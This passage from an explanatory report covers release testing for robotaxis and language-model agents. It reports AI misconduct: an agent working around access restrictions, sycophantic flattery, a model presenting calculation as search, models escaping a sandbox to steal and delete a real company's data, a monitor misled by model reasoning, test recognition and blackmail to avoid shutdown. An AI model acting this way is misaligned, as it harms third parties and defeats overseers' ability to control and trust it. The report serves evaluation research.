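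A regression would barely change such a figure, though. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have five. If an update adds one more, Waymo's crashes go up by a fifth, but the headline reduction only drops from 95% to 94%. The crash record is useful for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but much too coarse for deciding whether to release the next version.

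The absence of collisions in these incidents is also weak evidence of a low collision risk. By the same calculation as for any clean run, 11 closed-lane events without a collision rule out only a collision risk above 24% per event. That calculation assumes the events were independent, which the three on 9 November probably were not.

Waymo filed one more recall in November, this time after a collision. A police officer was directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car followed the officer's instructions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Simulation could have exposed this fault, but only if someone had thought to include an obstruction, such as a lorry passing in front of the officer.

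## Language-model agents as controllers

A language model that operates a computer can do far more than a robotaxi, which can only steer, accelerate or brake, even when it misjudges a closed lane. The model may also affect systems that its developers never meant it to reach.

### From text to actions

A language model takes in text and generates more text. It becomes a controller, which developers call an agent, when a program carries out some of what it writes. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an error on a website. The model writes a command that lists the site's files, and the program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, perhaps to edit one of the files, and this repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. This is a closed loop because each command can change the results of later ones.

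An agent's action can be any text, which the model builds from tokens (words or parts of words). If a model can choose from 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of 20 tokens, though most are nonsense. A more serious difficulty is that the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. Agents also have no reliable equivalent of braking to a stop, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

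An agent's inputs are open-ended too, and they can contain instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only on an internal channel. It was working on a public benchmark whose rules called for public submissions, and it spent an hour finding a way around its access restrictions so that it could follow those rules instead. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions. The developers had wanted a more persistent model, and this behaviour was a side effect.

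### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot works in a loop even without tools, because its replies influence what the user writes next. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

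The version then went through the usual checks. The offline tests, which run without real users, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users.

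A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the replies, and part of the training had rewarded replies that users liked. Adding users would have made this misleading measurement more precise.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, which left little time for a gate between stages. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. The old version was back about five days after the rollout began, whereas Waymo took 89 days from releasing the school-bus regression to repairing its last car. OpenAI could act faster partly because it runs the model on its own servers.

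OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over poor behaviour even if the trial results look good. That seems right, though it makes the decision depend on judgement. The company doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reduce their dependence on hand-written tests by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 paper from OpenAI, describe the procedure:

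1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old version, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new version write the next reply.
3. Use another model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count known ones.
4. Treat the share of bad replies as a forecast, and repeat the count on real conversations after the release.

This resembles log replay in driving and has the same weakness, because the user's next message in the record responds to the old version's reply. The team therefore generated only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the forecasts.

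The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted it in seven, about as well as guessing. Replay's advantage is large, but with so few cases, McNemar's test gives at least a 6% probability that a gap this size would arise by chance.

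The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test, because the team fixed them before looking at the results. On average, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. That comparison favours replay, since a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed, and developers don't know in advance which ones will. Still, replay can sometimes warn developers of a regression, which a forecast of no change cannot do.

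According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21 and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

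To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because the model was the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay system or from chance, much as comparing an old driving version with itself exposes false flips. Most of the largest errors came from the replay system. Without those errors, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably.

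Replay is unlikely to catch rare failures. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has a 90% chance of missing it, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily. The grader also has to recognise the fault. Replay before the GPT-4o release could probably have produced the sycophantic replies, but a grader that checked only for forbidden content would have passed them.

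Outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations, so the team repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly low for such old data.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent is harder to replay because its commands depend on files and services that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the result of each command. The second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only network services.

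The test used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A third model was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. The simulated runs therefore looked realistic to one judge, but the test doesn't show that every result in them was correct. The original run also becomes a less useful guide when the new version takes a very different path, which is when a developer most needs an accurate simulation.

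OpenAI has also used replay to check a fix. After its persistent agent misbehaved during limited internal use, the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and retrained the model. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, because steps that are acceptable individually can together produce an unacceptable result. It then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Keeping the first release small helped, but replaying known failures gives little evidence about new ones.

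### A simulation connected to real systems

A simulated test is safe only if it is isolated from the outside world. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four cases in which this isolation failed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In these exercises, the models had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

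In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text on the practice machine. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into other systems but stopped once it recognised in its reasoning that they were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in a later search, after its first scan had missed the relevant transcripts.

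Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with small edits to find out what the models' actions depended on. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real company's system.

| Edit to the transcript | Reruns in which it acted |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

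The model's reasoning had already described the company as real, so more evidence of this changed little, but whether the model had permission did matter. By contrast, Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and it stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of its monitors would probably also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning. The claim that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too. A barrier that blocks the connection doesn't depend on the model's reasoning,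 and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

The company then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times with each model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test program is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in use. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was fake.

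### Tests that a model can recognise

Language models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that they may then behave differently, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave after deployment.

If a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only in situations like those tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use. It classified 99% to 100% of standard test records as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model with this ability behaved well only when it detected a test, 3,000 clean results would provide no evidence about its behaviour in roughly 95% of real use. This is a worst case, since a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily act on it. The classifications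 also seem to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour and bias the result in either direction. If the model behaves better, the test understates the risk. In Anthropic's exercise, harmful actions were associated with the stated belief that something was fake, so the test may have overstated the risk. An update can change how often a model recognises tests as well as how it behaves, so comparing versions doesn't remove this bias. Anthropic's newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, but they also caused severe harm less often when they reached that conclusion. That suggests a real improvement, although its size is uncertain.

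More realistic tests reduce the problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. AISI extended Petri, an open-source tool, to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models raised the possibility of a test much less often in the extended version than in Petri itself. Even so, in AISI's research on whether agents sabotage safety work, every model tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

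### Training on the test

Developers who find a failure want to train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this fixes the underlying problem or only the test result. The tests put a model into fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

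The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The misbehaviour rate fell only to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a developer who relied on the test score would have overestimated the improvement.

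Another set of examples, quite different from the test, showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving careful advice. Training on these examples matched the improvement with a twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did best in an older version of the separate audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs instead of about 1%.

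These results come mostly from one older model and from invented dilemmas. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that better results on tests based on real incidents did lead to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. The two findings are compatible if tests taken from real use cover more of what matters. With either kind of test, developers need some they never use for training, because a model's score on familiar cases can improve without its behaviour improving elsewhere.

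### Agents that rewrite their own skills

Some agents change between releases because they store instructions and small programs, called skills, and rewrite them after new tasks. The weights of the language model stay the same. Each rewrite can break something that worked before.

*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for testing each rewrite of an agent's skill before accepting it. A language model turns the skill's past successes and failures into eight tests. Some check the final result, some check that the agent took the necessary steps, and others check that it did not repeat an old mistake. If the new skill passes all eight, it replaces the old one. If it fails critical checks in more than half of the tests, the method rejects it. Otherwise the agent gets up to three attempts to repair it.

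On average, the gate accepted 226 of every 300 proposed updates immediately, sent 51 for repair and rejected 23. About three-quarters of the repairs succeeded, so it rejected about 36 updates in total, or 12.0%. Yi and colleagues call a rejection a rollback, although the old skill had stayed in place. Across 12 combinations of agent and task set, the gate raised average accuracy on old tasks from 42.6% to 52.4%, while accuracy on new tasks fell only slightly, from 55.1% to 54.1%.

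The tests have to stay fixed while the agent repairs a skill. When a model wrote new tests to suit each repaired version, 24% of the accepted repairs worsened performance on old tasks, compared with 9% when the tests stayed the same.

In a check with 300 harmful and 300 harmless edits, the gate missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly rejected 8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 proposed edits were harmful, the gate would stop 89 of them and let 11 through, but it would also reject 72 harmless edits, so almost half of its rejections would be wrong. The gate did somewhat worse on edits the agents had proposed themselves.

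It also had trouble with skills that depend on each other. When two skills with a shared component changed together, an extra joint test caught 71% of the regressions that separate tests had missed, but it caught only 52% when five connected skills changed. Its results were weakest for irreversible actions, because the test environment resets after each run. Restoring an old skill also cannot undo what the agent has already done with the new one, such as deleting a customer's files.
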